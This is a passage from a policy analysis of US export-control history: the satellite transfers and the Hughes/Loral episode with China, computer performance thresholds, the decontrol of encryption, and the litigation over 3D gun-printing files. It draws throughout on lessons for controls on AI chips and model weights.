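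Clinton's decision went against an interagency recommendation from 1995 but not against the agencies' final position. Christopher (1998), in *Satellite Exports*, an article whose headline continued "Nobody Was Overruled", confirmed that an interagency committee had recommended in 1995 that State keep some of the satellites. Reinsch testified that State, Defense and Commerce all eventually supported the transfer, partly because the new executive order protected their right to object. Both men were defending a decision that had become a scandal, but GAO had written in January 1997, more than a year before the scandal broke, that the agencies had developed "a common recommendation to the President".

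Most likely, State was overruled on the decision it had made in October and then, with Defense, agreed to terms. The two departments may have signed a recommendation they would not have written because they knew which way the White House leaned, but the public record does not show how willing they were. The President acted against the advice they had given five months earlier, but it would be too strong to say that he acted against their final advice.

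Defense and State won valuable terms in bargaining over the transfer. Commerce agreed to require a licence for every destination and to judge applications using language borrowed from the Arms Export Control Act, State's statute. The majority vote on disputed satellite applications also dates from this bargain. Defense and State could bargain for these controls because they knew about the transfer in advance.

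Even so, GAO found that Defense had lost influence. State had routinely deferred to Defense's security concerns. Under Commerce, Defense had to win over a majority of the agencies or take its objection to the cabinet-level board, which no one had done in recent years. Reinsch disputed this, noting that State, Defense and the arms control agency had all agreed to every satellite licence since the transfer. But by April 1998 Commerce had issued only three such licences for launches in China. GAO also found that neither system had ever denied a licence for a satellite launch. The two systems differed mostly in the conditions attached to a licence and who enforced them.

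### Two failed launches

China launched American satellites on its Long March rockets, which it had developed alongside its long-range missiles. On 26 January 1995, a Long March exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a Hughes satellite. On 15 February 1996, another Long March destroyed Intelsat-708, built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more launches, and American engineers helped investigate the failures.

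In the Apstar-2 case, Hughes wrote an analysis of the failure and asked Commerce whether it could share it with China. Because Commerce had licensed the satellite, a single licensing officer there cleared the report without consulting State or Defense. Defense sent monitors only when State had issued the licence, so it did not monitor the launch or the investigation. Three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996 went unmonitored for the same reason. A senior Defense official later testified that he knew of no technology from those launches that had helped China's missiles or military satellites.

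Hughes and Commerce said the report was harmless. Reinsch told Congress that Hughes had done the analysis without Chinese participation, and that a review he ordered in 1998 had found no risk to national security. The review also found that Commerce should have sent the report to State first. Defense got the documents only in July 1998. Its assessment that December described months of joint work and meetings in China. According to Defense, Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they modelled the forces on the rocket's nose cone. It had also shown them how to improve their "coupled loads analysis", the calculation of how a rocket and its cargo strain each other in flight. Defense thought this could contribute to China's missiles but probably had not changed the military balance. It did not examine whether China's armed forces had used the information.

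A Loral executive chaired a committee of several satellite companies, including Hughes, that reviewed the Intelsat-708 failure. It met in California in April 1996 and then in Beijing, where 22 Chinese engineers and officials attended. The committee generally accepted China's explanation, a bad solder joint in the guidance system, and on 7 May a draft of its report went to the Chinese participants. Loral told State and Defense on 13 May. The company admitted breaking its own policy by not consulting State first, but denied passing on anything sensitive.

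Neither episode resulted from the 1996 transfer. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* noted that the Loral and Hughes incident preceded it, and the rules that moved the remaining satellites did not appear until that autumn. But the Apstar-2 case shows how, after the 1992 transfer, one official could treat a question about rocket failures as a routine matter under an existing licence once a satellite was on Commerce's list. Defense and State had been consulted about the list, but that did not ensure that anyone would ask them about this report.

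### What the investigators found

The public learned of the affair in April 1998, when Gerth and Bonner (1998) reported in the *New York Times* that a federal grand jury was investigating two companies over space expertise given to China. They added that Clinton had recently let one of the companies export similar technology, over the objections of Justice Department officials. Congress held more than a dozen hearings that year. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously in December, and a declassified version appeared in May 1999.

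The Cox Committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information and know-how without the required licences. It believed this help had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. According to an interagency review that the committee cited, the greatest concern was that Chinese engineers had watched Western engineers diagnose a failure and could apply the method to every rocket and missile they built. The committee cleared Motorola of a separate charge of helping China design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket, which some analysts feared China could adapt for warheads.

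The Senate Intelligence Committee was more guarded. It found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. But it agreed that the information enabled China to improve its present and future missiles. Officials and experts disagreed about how much it had helped. The admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific said any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally", while Henry Sokolski, a former Defense Department official, thought every satellite deal had helped China perfect its military rockets.

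Part of this disagreement was about how closely a launch rocket resembles a missile. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology and equipment and found that six were the same in both, four were similar and only the warhead was unique to missiles. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Long March rockets were longer than the related missile and had larger nose cones, so they faced stresses that the missile did not. In his view, some of what Hughes taught would have been of little use to a missile designer.

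Some critics cited China's launch record, which went from a string of failures to 27 reported successes in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. American engineers may have helped by sharing what they knew, but the record does not prove it. Chinese investigators had traced the failures to poor quality control, which China could have improved without help. Nor is a better launch record direct evidence of better missiles.

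The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations, and no court ruled on the matter. Loral agreed in 2002 to a $20 million civil settlement without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged "the nature and seriousness of the offenses charged".

### Congress takes the decision away

Before the Cox Committee reported, Congress returned commercial satellites to the munitions list through the defence authorization act for fiscal 1999, which Clinton signed on 17 October 1998. The change took effect on 15 March 1999. The executive branch normally decides what goes on that list, but section 1513 of the act put satellites there by law, so a president could no longer remove them without a new statute.

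Other sections addressed problems with the launches. Companies now needed a licence to help investigate a failed launch, and intelligence officials had to review applications for launches abroad. Congress exempted launches by members of NATO and other major allies. Before missile equipment or technology could go to China, the President had to certify to Congress that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. The House had wanted to ban satellite exports to China outright, but negotiators for the two chambers dropped the ban.

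Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the transfer and would carry it out in a way consistent with Commerce's existing process. The National Security Council reportedly drafted an executive order to keep a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal State's decisions. In December 1998 the chairmen of six congressional committees warned the President not to violate the law. State's plan of January 1999 gave the chairmen most of what they wanted. Commerce could comment on a licence but not block it, and Defense got a veto that Commerce could not appeal.

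Defense thus ended up with more power over satellites than it had before 1996. It gained that power because Congress acted after a scandal, not through any right to be consulted about Commerce's list.

### The dispute over lost sales

American manufacturers soon complained that the new law was driving customers to Europe. In February 2001 the Satellite Industry Association, their trade group, claimed that California's satellite companies had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs. It also said that the American share of large communications satellites ordered from American and European manufacturers had fallen from 76 per cent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 per cent (13 orders) in 2000.

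These percentages imply about 25 orders in 1997 and 29 in 2000. American companies won six fewer orders while European competitors won about ten more, so a shrinking market does not explain the fall. But the association started its comparison from a peak year, and the law took effect only in March 1999, so some of the decline may have come earlier. It may also have had other causes, such as better European satellites or a weaker euro, and two figures three years apart are not enough to separate them.

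Demand weakened after 2000, so later losses are harder to attribute to export controls. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001 before recovering to 24 in 2002, and Boeing complained of overcapacity in the industry. American missile sanctions also effectively blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001, and China had launched no foreign satellite commercially since 2000.

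Supporters of the law also cited a June 2001 GAO finding that State and Commerce took similar amounts of time to process licences. This weakens the complaint about delay but does not refute it. Manufacturers had told GAO years earlier that they also disliked State's unpredictability, the sanctions that came with its list and the requirement to notify Congress of large sales. A foreign buyer might choose a European satellite to avoid those risks even if the average American licence arrived on time.

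In 2001 the House International Relations Committee approved a proposal to return satellites to Commerce, except those going to China for launch. The House Armed Services Committee removed the proposal in March 2002, and the full House never voted on the bill.

### The power returns, with conditions

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2010, Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list. The departments reported in April 2012 that most commercial communications satellites, and some less capable Earth-observation satellites, could move to Commerce's list without harming national security. They did not recommend loosening controls on exports to China.

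The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed in January 2013, restored the President's power to decide which control list should cover satellites. It required him to determine that the first removal from the munitions list was in the interest of national security. It also left in place section 38(f) of the Arms Export Control Act, which requires the President to notify Congress before removing items from that list. The 2013 act barred exporting the transferred satellites to China, North Korea or state sponsors of terrorism, or launching them from those countries. State and Commerce published the new rules in May 2014, and most of the satellites moved to the Commerce list that November.

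The 2014 transfer restored much of Clinton's 1996 transfer, but Defense had produced a written assessment before Congress allowed the move, and sales to China were prohibited. About five years passed between Congress's request and the change in the lists.

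## High-performance computers and encryption, 1996–2006: raising thresholds and moving software

Computers are the closest precedent for AI chips, because officials controlled them by a performance number. Unlike satellites, which moved from one department's list to another's, computers stayed on Commerce's list, and presidents freed more of them by raising the number above which exporters needed a licence. These decisions show how little evidence the agencies needed to agree on an increase, and what happened when Congress asked for more evidence. The Defense Department took part in them, so they are not evidence of what happens when Commerce acts alone.

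Encryption software is a better precedent for model weights because both can be exported as files. Encryption moved from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's in 1996, and Commerce lifted most of the controls in 2000.

### A performance number and four tiers

Regulators measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This was a machine's theoretical speed, which could differ from its speed on a particular job. An ordinary personal computer of 1998, with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, scored about 408 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, records that Commerce required a licence above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994.

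President Clinton announced a new system on 5 October 1995 that sorted countries into four tiers, and Commerce put it into force in January 1996. The 28 countries in tier 1, mostly in Western Europe, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 had 106 countries, including South Korea and Poland, and exporters needed a licence to sell them anything above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers and weapons programmes only up to 2,000. The seven countries in tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total embargo.

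The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 then rose five times in two and a half years.

| Announced | Licence threshold, tier 3 civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The threshold for military buyers went from 2,000 to 6,500 in 1999, and the government dropped the separate military level in 2000.

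Any fixed performance limit on computers was going to need revision as computers got faster. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 threshold would have covered many ordinary office machines. It was harder to decide how far to raise the threshold each time, and what the agencies should find out before doing so, than to see that it had to rise.

### What officials knew in 1995

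GAO reviewed the first of these increases in September 1998 at the request of a Senate subcommittee chairman. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency all referred the auditors to a Stanford University study that Commerce and Defense had jointly commissioned. The study, by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. It also found that many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. The study appeared in November 1995, a month after Clinton's announcement, but officials already had its findings. Defense used them in slides dated 17 October for a House committee briefing.

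GAO found no data to support the claim that the computers were uncontrollable. The study argued that once a model had been on open sale for two years, its buyers would start replacing it and the maker would lose track of the old machines. It assumed that some computers would reach countries of concern and that preventing this would cost too much, but it did not estimate the cost. Its figure for how many machines were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 when the study treated anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

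Nobody had worked out what China, Russia or India might do with the computers either. Commerce and Defense had asked the Stanford team to assess this, but the lead author said the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. A former head of counterproliferation policy at Defense told GAO that the department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at Energy's weapons laboratories had gathered information on how such countries could use computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce said this information did not reach the people making the decision.

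Energy completed a formal study in June 1998, two and a half years after the increase, and concluded that China's nuclear programme would gain the most from high-performance computers, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had both conducted nuclear tests that May, could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, all of which were below the 7,000 threshold for civilian buyers.

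Defense replied that it had "considered" the security risks in 1995, but gave GAO no documents showing how. Commerce argued that computing power mattered less than GAO supposed, since many military tasks could run on ordinary machines. When GAO asked for the research behind this view, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. The National Security Council refused to show the auditors the analyses the agencies had used to reach the final decision, so the government may have had better evidence than GAO saw. But Defense officials and the Stanford study's author confirmed that no one had done a threat assessment.

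Every department that ECRA now requires Commerce to consult took part in the review, so Commerce would have complied with section 4813(a) if that section had existed in 1995. The Energy Department was among them, but its own laboratories' findings played no part in the decision.

The increase sharply reduced the number of exports the government reviewed. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Over the same period, recorded exports to tier 3 rose from 25 machines to 171, although the cut-off for counting them also changed slightly. China received 77 between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian, often without the intelligence they needed to judge.

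Some exporters made mistakes or broke the law. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which later returned it. The new rules did not permit these sales, but with fewer license applications, officials had fewer chances to notice a suspicious buyer before the computer left.

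### Congress adds notice, objections and a wait

Reports that Russia and China had obtained American supercomputers led Congress to write its own safeguards into the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998. Clinton signed it on 18 November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

Section 1211, reprinted in the U.S. Code, required anyone planning to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country to notify Commerce. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to Defense, Energy, State and the arms control agency. Commerce or any of the other agencies could object in writing within ten days of the notice. If any of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence in the ordinary way; otherwise, the export could go ahead.

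Clinton's officials thought the notices would overwhelm them, and Samuel Berger, by then national security adviser, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* disputed this, citing testimony from William Reinsch of Commerce that implied only about two notices a week. The actual number was much higher. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports and found that most had gone ahead without a licence. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker citing GAO said that security concerns had led the government to require a licence application in more than 10 per cent of cases. Before the act, officials would not have seen those sales in advance unless the exporter had asked about the buyer.

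The act also required Commerce to check each of these computers after delivery. Commerce had completed 104 of the 390 checks due on exports from fiscal 1998, and by 2002 it had more than 700 checks outstanding in China. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but they could not easily tell what its owner was running on it.

Section 1211 also set conditions for raising the 2,000 MTOPS level. The President had to consult the heads of the same five agencies, send Congress a report and then wait before the new level took effect. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers sold comparable computers, all potential military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. Removing a country from tier 3 required a separate report and a 120-day wait, and Congress barred the removal of any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO, which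 meant Russia and China.

This procedure was much stricter than the one ECRA now provides for changes to the control list. Congress placed the duty to consult on the President personally, so a president could not avoid it by giving the Secretary an order. Congress also specified the number of days and the contents of the report, and required that the report go to the armed services committees as well as the banking and foreign affairs committees.

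### Whether the wait slowed anything

The wait was originally six months. In October 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days, excluding any days after a final adjournment.

The wait did slow increases in the notice level, the figure above which exporters had to notify Commerce. Each increase came into force about six months after it was announced. In July 1999 Clinton announced a rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect around the start of February 2000. On 1 February he announced the next increase, to 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. The second announcement came as soon as the first wait ended, so the administration seems to have treated the delay as a matter of scheduling.

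The licence threshold could change faster than the notice level. GAO reported in December 2000 that the President had raised the licence threshold for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS that August, "effective immediately". *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of Commerce's annual report on export controls, describes the same package as not fully effective until the next fiscal year because of the wait. Both accounts can be true if the licence threshold rose at once and only the change to the notice level was delayed. Until the notice level rose, the exporter of a 25,000 MTOPS computer to China no longer had to apply for a licence but still had to give ten days' notice, and Defense could still insist on an application.

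By 2002 the delay was short. President Bush announced the increase to 190,000 on 2 January, and it took effect on 5 March.

The procedure did not block any of the increases in the table. Clinton recommended in January 2001 that his successor seek its repeal, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep it. Congress had required GAO to review the President's reports, and GAO repeatedly found them incomplete. Even so, the act allowed a president to raise the threshold after the waiting period.

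### The increase to 190,000 MTOPS

The 2002 threshold increase had a weak factual basis. The Departments of Defense, Commerce, State and Energy jointly prepared the President's report to Congress, with the National Security Council coordinating. The report predicted that servers built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and performing at close to 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2002, and it listed ten companies as their makers.

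GAO contacted all ten companies and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to because they saw too little software and too few customers. The prediction had come from the industry. An alliance of computer companies had asked for a higher threshold in August 2001, and its co-chairmen included Unisys's head of government affairs. Commerce could have formally assessed foreign supply, but its officials said that the industry had already made its case informally. Senior officials also told GAO that they lacked the resources for such studies.

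There was also little sign that American companies were losing business. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

The report contained even less about military use. Defense's figures showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of its computing needs. Energy had concluded in April 2001 that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS was 19 times that. Defense officials who worked on the report told GAO that the threshold was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military applications.

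The best defence of the increase was that limits on single machines no longer achieved much, because buyers could link smaller computers into a cluster. State accepted some of GAO's criticisms but maintained this argument, noting that American weapons laboratories were themselves moving to clusters. GAO had written in December 2000 that clustering made the control system ineffective. In 2002 it still objected that clusters were slower and harder to run than a single machine from a manufacturer, and that the higher threshold let foreign buyers avoid those difficulties.

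Defense was divided on this. Its offices for science and for technology security policy thought clusters had made all computer controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews exports, thought foreign governments still had serious difficulty building clusters. A rule that Commerce must consult "Defense" does not specify which of these offices answers.

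Commerce also objected that the United States had not raised its control threshold. It told GAO that the list still controlled computers above 28,000 MTOPS, the figure agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that the 190,000 figure applied only to a licence exception. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same. The distinction matters for any duty that applies only to changes in the list. Section 1211 avoided this dispute because Congress had tied its requirements to the performance level.

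### A new formula, and what it leaves out

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. This time the agencies did more work beforehand. In 2004 Defense and Energy ran an assessment of the government's own computing needs and benchmark tests. Officials from Defense, Energy, State and Commerce then agreed that MTOPS did not separate ordinary machines from the specialised ones that mattered most for national security. The United States proposed a new threshold to the Wassenaar members in April 2005, and they accepted it that December. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April.

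The formula counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by a weight of 0.9 for computers with vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, or 0.3 for other computers. A vector computer therefore reached the 0.75 threshold at about 0.83 trillion calculations a second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and any other computer reached it at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

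GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found gaps. The agencies had not recorded why they chose 0.75 over other possible thresholds. The President's report did not mention that, under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 could go to China, India or Russia without a licence or conditions. Defense answered that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so fast. That may be true, but the administration had not asked Congress to change the requirement.

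The new formula left out operations on shorter numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that these operations had become common in cheap processors and could make a computer's scientific capability look up to twice as great as it was. Leaving them out made sense in 2006, but the same formula would miss most of the work AI chips do, which uses short numbers, often 16 or 8 bits long. TPP counts these operations for that reason. An agency can therefore loosen a control by changing either the formula or the threshold, and people outside the technical staff may not notice what a new formula leaves out.

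The clustering argument is in one way stronger for chips than it was for computers, because developers already train large models on thousands of linked chips. A buyer can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and networking. The argument from ordinary progress also applies, since some chips that are not for data centres already exceed the main TPP threshold. Both arguments are reasons to review the threshold regularly, but neither shows how high it should be. The Itanium episode suggests that Commerce should check a manufacturer's forecast before relying on it.

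Section 1211 covers the overall performance level of "digital computers", so on its wording BIS could raise the TPP threshold for AI chips in 3A090 without the report and waiting period that the section requires for computers. In 2017 President Trump delegated the job of preparing these reports to the Secretary of Commerce, so even for computers, the department that proposes an increase now writes the justification for it.

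### Encryption moves to Commerce

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most commercial encryption as a munition. Companies wanted to sell it abroad. Intelligence agencies feared losing access to foreign communications, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would stop working. In November 1996 Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which transferred commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List.

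In return, the order added the Justice Department, the FBI's parent department, to the departments reviewing encryption applications and gave it a vote when they disagreed. It did so by amending Executive Order 12981, which covered licence review. Defense and State had made a similar bargain over satellites a few months earlier.

Clinton's order also allowed Commerce's controls to include measures to develop "key recovery", a system in which a third party holds a spare key that investigators can obtain. The transfer was to take effect as soon as the products were on Commerce's list, which avoided a gap between the two systems. The order stated that it created no right to judicial review. Clinton also determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products. A year earlier, his administration had used the opposite reasoning for computers,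 arguing that widespread supply made control pointless.

Software is difficult to control because its source code is text that a person can read, and the export rules generally don't restrict published information. One clause of the order, as reprinted in the U.S. Code, addressed this by requiring Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might convey, and barred Commerce from treating the software as "technology". Under this approach, putting encryption code on the internet could count as an export even though anyone could already read the same code in a book.

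The policy lasted about three years. The White House announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the control, and Attorney General Janet Reno and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre took part in the briefing. Under the rules that Commerce issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals in most countries after a one-time technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where to find it. Exports to seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism remained banned.

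Commerce did this mainly through licence exceptions, so encryption stayed on the list. Justice knew the change was coming and kept its vote on licence applications, but companies now had to file far fewer of them. When an agency accepts a role in licensing as compensation for a transfer, that role can lose most of its value if a later rule removes the need for licences.

BIS classed model weights as technology, the category that Clinton had ruled out for encryption. Because 4E091 covered only unpublished weights, a company could end the control on its own model by publishing the weights. The encryption rules allowed nothing similar until 2000, and even then they required notice.

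Encryption was also much easier for foreigners to reproduce than model weights are. The main methods were public, and a competent programmer could use them to write a strong encryption program. Recreating a large model's weights from a description would require repeating the costly training. The case for control is therefore stronger for weights than it was for encryption, at least until foreign developers train or publish models of similar ability.

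After encryption controls were loosened in 2000, a company with a new encryption product generally still had to submit it for technical review before using the main licence exception. Officials could therefore learn what was going abroad even though they no longer licensed each sale. When BIS deleted 4E091, the entry for model weights, it did not replace the licence requirement with a similar review, so the government was left with less information than it had after the 2000 change.

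## Gun-printing files, 2018–2021: a removal challenged in court

In July 2018 the State Department lifted its control on computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a gun. A group of American states sued and won. The department had not notified Congress, and the judge saw no sign that the Defense Department had agreed to the decision. In 2020 the State and Commerce Departments tried again to lift the control, using a slower procedure. The states won at first but lost on appeal in 2021, because the court held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions.

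The files were on the US Munitions List, which has stricter rules on removals than Commerce's list. Like model weights, they cannot be reliably recalled once others have copied them.

### The rules for the munitions list

Section 38(f) of the Arms Export Control Act, as printed in TRAC's *Control of arms exports and imports*, provides that the President "may not remove any item from the Munitions List until 30 days after" notifying the foreign affairs committees of both houses. The notice must describe any controls that will apply to the item under other laws. The committees cannot veto the removal, but they get a month to question officials or start work on a bill. For removals from Commerce's list, ECRA requires only notice "in advance".

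The Defense Department's role comes from a presidential order. *Executive Order -- Export Control Reform* (2013), or Executive Order 13637, delegated the President's power over the munitions list to the Secretary of State, but it requires that designations of items, "including changes in designations", "shall have the concurrence of the Secretary of Defense". Defense can therefore block a removal, whereas ECRA only entitles it to be consulted. But a president can end this requirement with another order, and section 6(c) of the current one denies anyone the right to enforce it in court.

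### State settles with Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, a company that wants people everywhere to have access to guns, posted design files for several weapons on its website at the end of 2012. State told the company that this might be an unlicensed export, since foreigners could download the files, and advised it to take them down and ask for a ruling on whether the munitions list covered them. State still had not ruled when the company sued in Texas in 2015, arguing among other things that the control violated its freedom of speech. A month later, State ruled that the list covered only some of the files.

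State defended the control in court for three years. It argued that the files could produce guns that metal detectors would miss, and that people could use the guns in assassinations or to attack aircraft. The trial judge refused to suspend the control, an appeals court agreed with him, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. In April 2018 State still told the Texas court that national security was at stake. Later that month it reached a tentative settlement that would let the company publish the files.

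Under the agreement described in the Western District of Washington's *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), the State Department would propose a rule taking the files off the munitions list. Until that rule was final, the department would exclude them through a "temporary modification" of the list and send the company a letter approving them for unlimited distribution. The agreement did not explain why the department had changed its position.

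State and Commerce proposed rules on 24 May that would move most small firearms to Commerce's list. Neither proposal mentioned printed guns. The comment period closed on 9 July, and the settlement became public the next day. State issued the temporary modification and the letter on 27 July, and Defense Distributed put files online that day. It had announced that the public could download them from 1 August.

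Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on 30 July. The next day Judge Robert Lasnik, of the federal trial court in Seattle, suspended the modification, and the company took down the files, which had been online for about four days.

### What Lasnik decided

Lasnik ruled twice more. On 27 August 2018 he issued a preliminary injunction that kept the control in place during the lawsuit. At that stage he had to decide only how likely the states were to win. He gave his final judgment on 12 November 2019 in the Western District of Washington's *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019).

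The states' best claim was that the State Department had not notified Congress. The department did not dispute this, but argued that section 38(f) did not require notice because it had not removed an "item". The munitions list describes broad categories, such as semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre, and that category remained on the list. Lasnik replied that the items are the things the categories describe. The department had itself ruled that the list covered these files, so freeing them removed an item. It also planned to notify Congress before issuing the final rule, but that would be too late for files it had already freed. In 2018 Lasnik found the states likely to win on this claim, and in 2019 he held the removal unlawful.

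On this reading, the 30-day wait applies even if State removes only one product from its list and leaves the category in place. A similar rule for Commerce's list would cover a small edit to 3A090 that removed a single chip.

The states also claimed that the State Department had given no adequate reasons for its decision. In 2018 Lasnik found only "serious questions" on this point, a weaker finding than likely success. He noted that the court was at a disadvantage because State had refused to hand over its internal record of the decision. By 2019 State had produced a record, and Lasnik held that the decision was arbitrary for two independent reasons. State had asked only whether small firearms gave the United States a "critical military or intelligence advantage", although Congress had told it to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy. It had also dropped its findings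 about undetectable guns without explaining why, less than two months after repeating its security concerns in court.

State's main defence was that several departments had spent years reviewing the munitions list, but that review had looked at small firearms in general. The company's lawyers found a 2014 presentation with two slides on printed guns, one with a photograph and the other with an assertion that export controls did nothing for American manufacturing or national security. Lasnik saw no indication that State had relied on the presentation.

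The claim about Defense's concurrence failed. Lasnik wrote in 2018 that there was "no indication" that the government had followed the required procedure, but he found the states unlikely to win on this claim because of section 6(c) of the executive order. He did not list the claim in his 2019 judgment, so he never had to decide whether Defense had concurred.

Defense had taken part in the general review, and government lawyers cited Defense's determination that the firearms were commonly available and gave no critical advantage. State could have argued that Defense had therefore agreed to release the printing files. But when Lasnik considered State's reasons, he did not accept the general review as a substitute for considering printed guns specifically, so he might have been just as sceptical that Defense had agreed.

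The missing concurrence did help the states establish standing to sue. Lasnik reasoned that a ruling in their favour might help them, because State might reconsider if it had to notify Congress and ask Defense. He also rejected the argument that export rules could not injure states at home. Americans can also download files posted on the internet, and the states feared that printed guns would evade their gun laws and the metal detectors in their courthouses and jails.

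The states also cited a tweet by President Trump as evidence that he disagreed with the State Department's decision. Lasnik answered that the President had delegated the power to the department without requiring his approval. Trump could still influence or even direct the decision, but he had not yet done so.

### The second attempt, in 2020

On 23 January 2020, State and Commerce issued final rules that together moved non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre, along with their technical data, from State's munitions list to Commerce's list. An estimated 10,000 State Department licences covered the affected products. State had issued 26 earlier rules since 2010 as part of the same effort to take less sensitive items off its list.

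The procedure was much fuller this time. State described an interagency effort, mainly with Defense, Commerce and the Justice Department's firearms bureau. The public had 45 days in 2018 to comment on the proposals. State had also told Lasnik it would notify Congress if it issued a final rule.

Under the proposals, posting a gun file online could have ended the control on it, because Commerce's regulations generally do not cover published information. Commerce acknowledged the problem and added a paragraph, section 734.7(c), to the final rule. It keeps control over files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, when someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer.

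Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. The Washington attorney general's office claimed that loopholes would leave Commerce unable to regulate printed guns "in any meaningful way". That overstates the problem, because the new paragraph covered the most obvious way to distribute the files. But the states had evidence that converting a file that was not ready to print took almost no skill, and they alleged that people could still share files without posting them online.

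The case went to Judge Richard Jones of the same court, the Western District of Washington. In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020), he recorded three claims by the states: that the public had not had a fair chance to comment, that the State Department's reasons were inadequate, and that its rule conflicted with the purposes of the Arms Export Control Act. The states no longer claimed that the department had failed to notify Congress or get the Defense Department's concurrence.

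Jones found the states likely to win their claim about public comment. Neither proposal had mentioned gun-printing files, and he wrote that Commerce's new paragraph "seemingly comes out of left field". He found serious questions on the other two claims. State had again relied on the absence of a critical military advantage, and he saw little in the record to explain why its earlier concerns no longer justified controlling the files. On 6 March 2020, three days before the rules were due to take effect, he ordered State to keep its existing control on the files but let the rest of the transfer go ahead.

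### The appeals court closes the door

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 27 April 2021 by two votes to one and told the trial court to dismiss the case. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), Judge Ryan Nelson held that Congress had barred judicial review of both rules, so the court did not decide whether the agencies had given good reasons or enough notice.

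Whether courts could review State's rule depended on the meaning of "designation" in section 38(h) of the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1989, the section has provided that the "designation" of items as defence articles "shall not be subject to judicial review". It does not mention removals, and both Lasnik and Jones had concluded that courts could review them.

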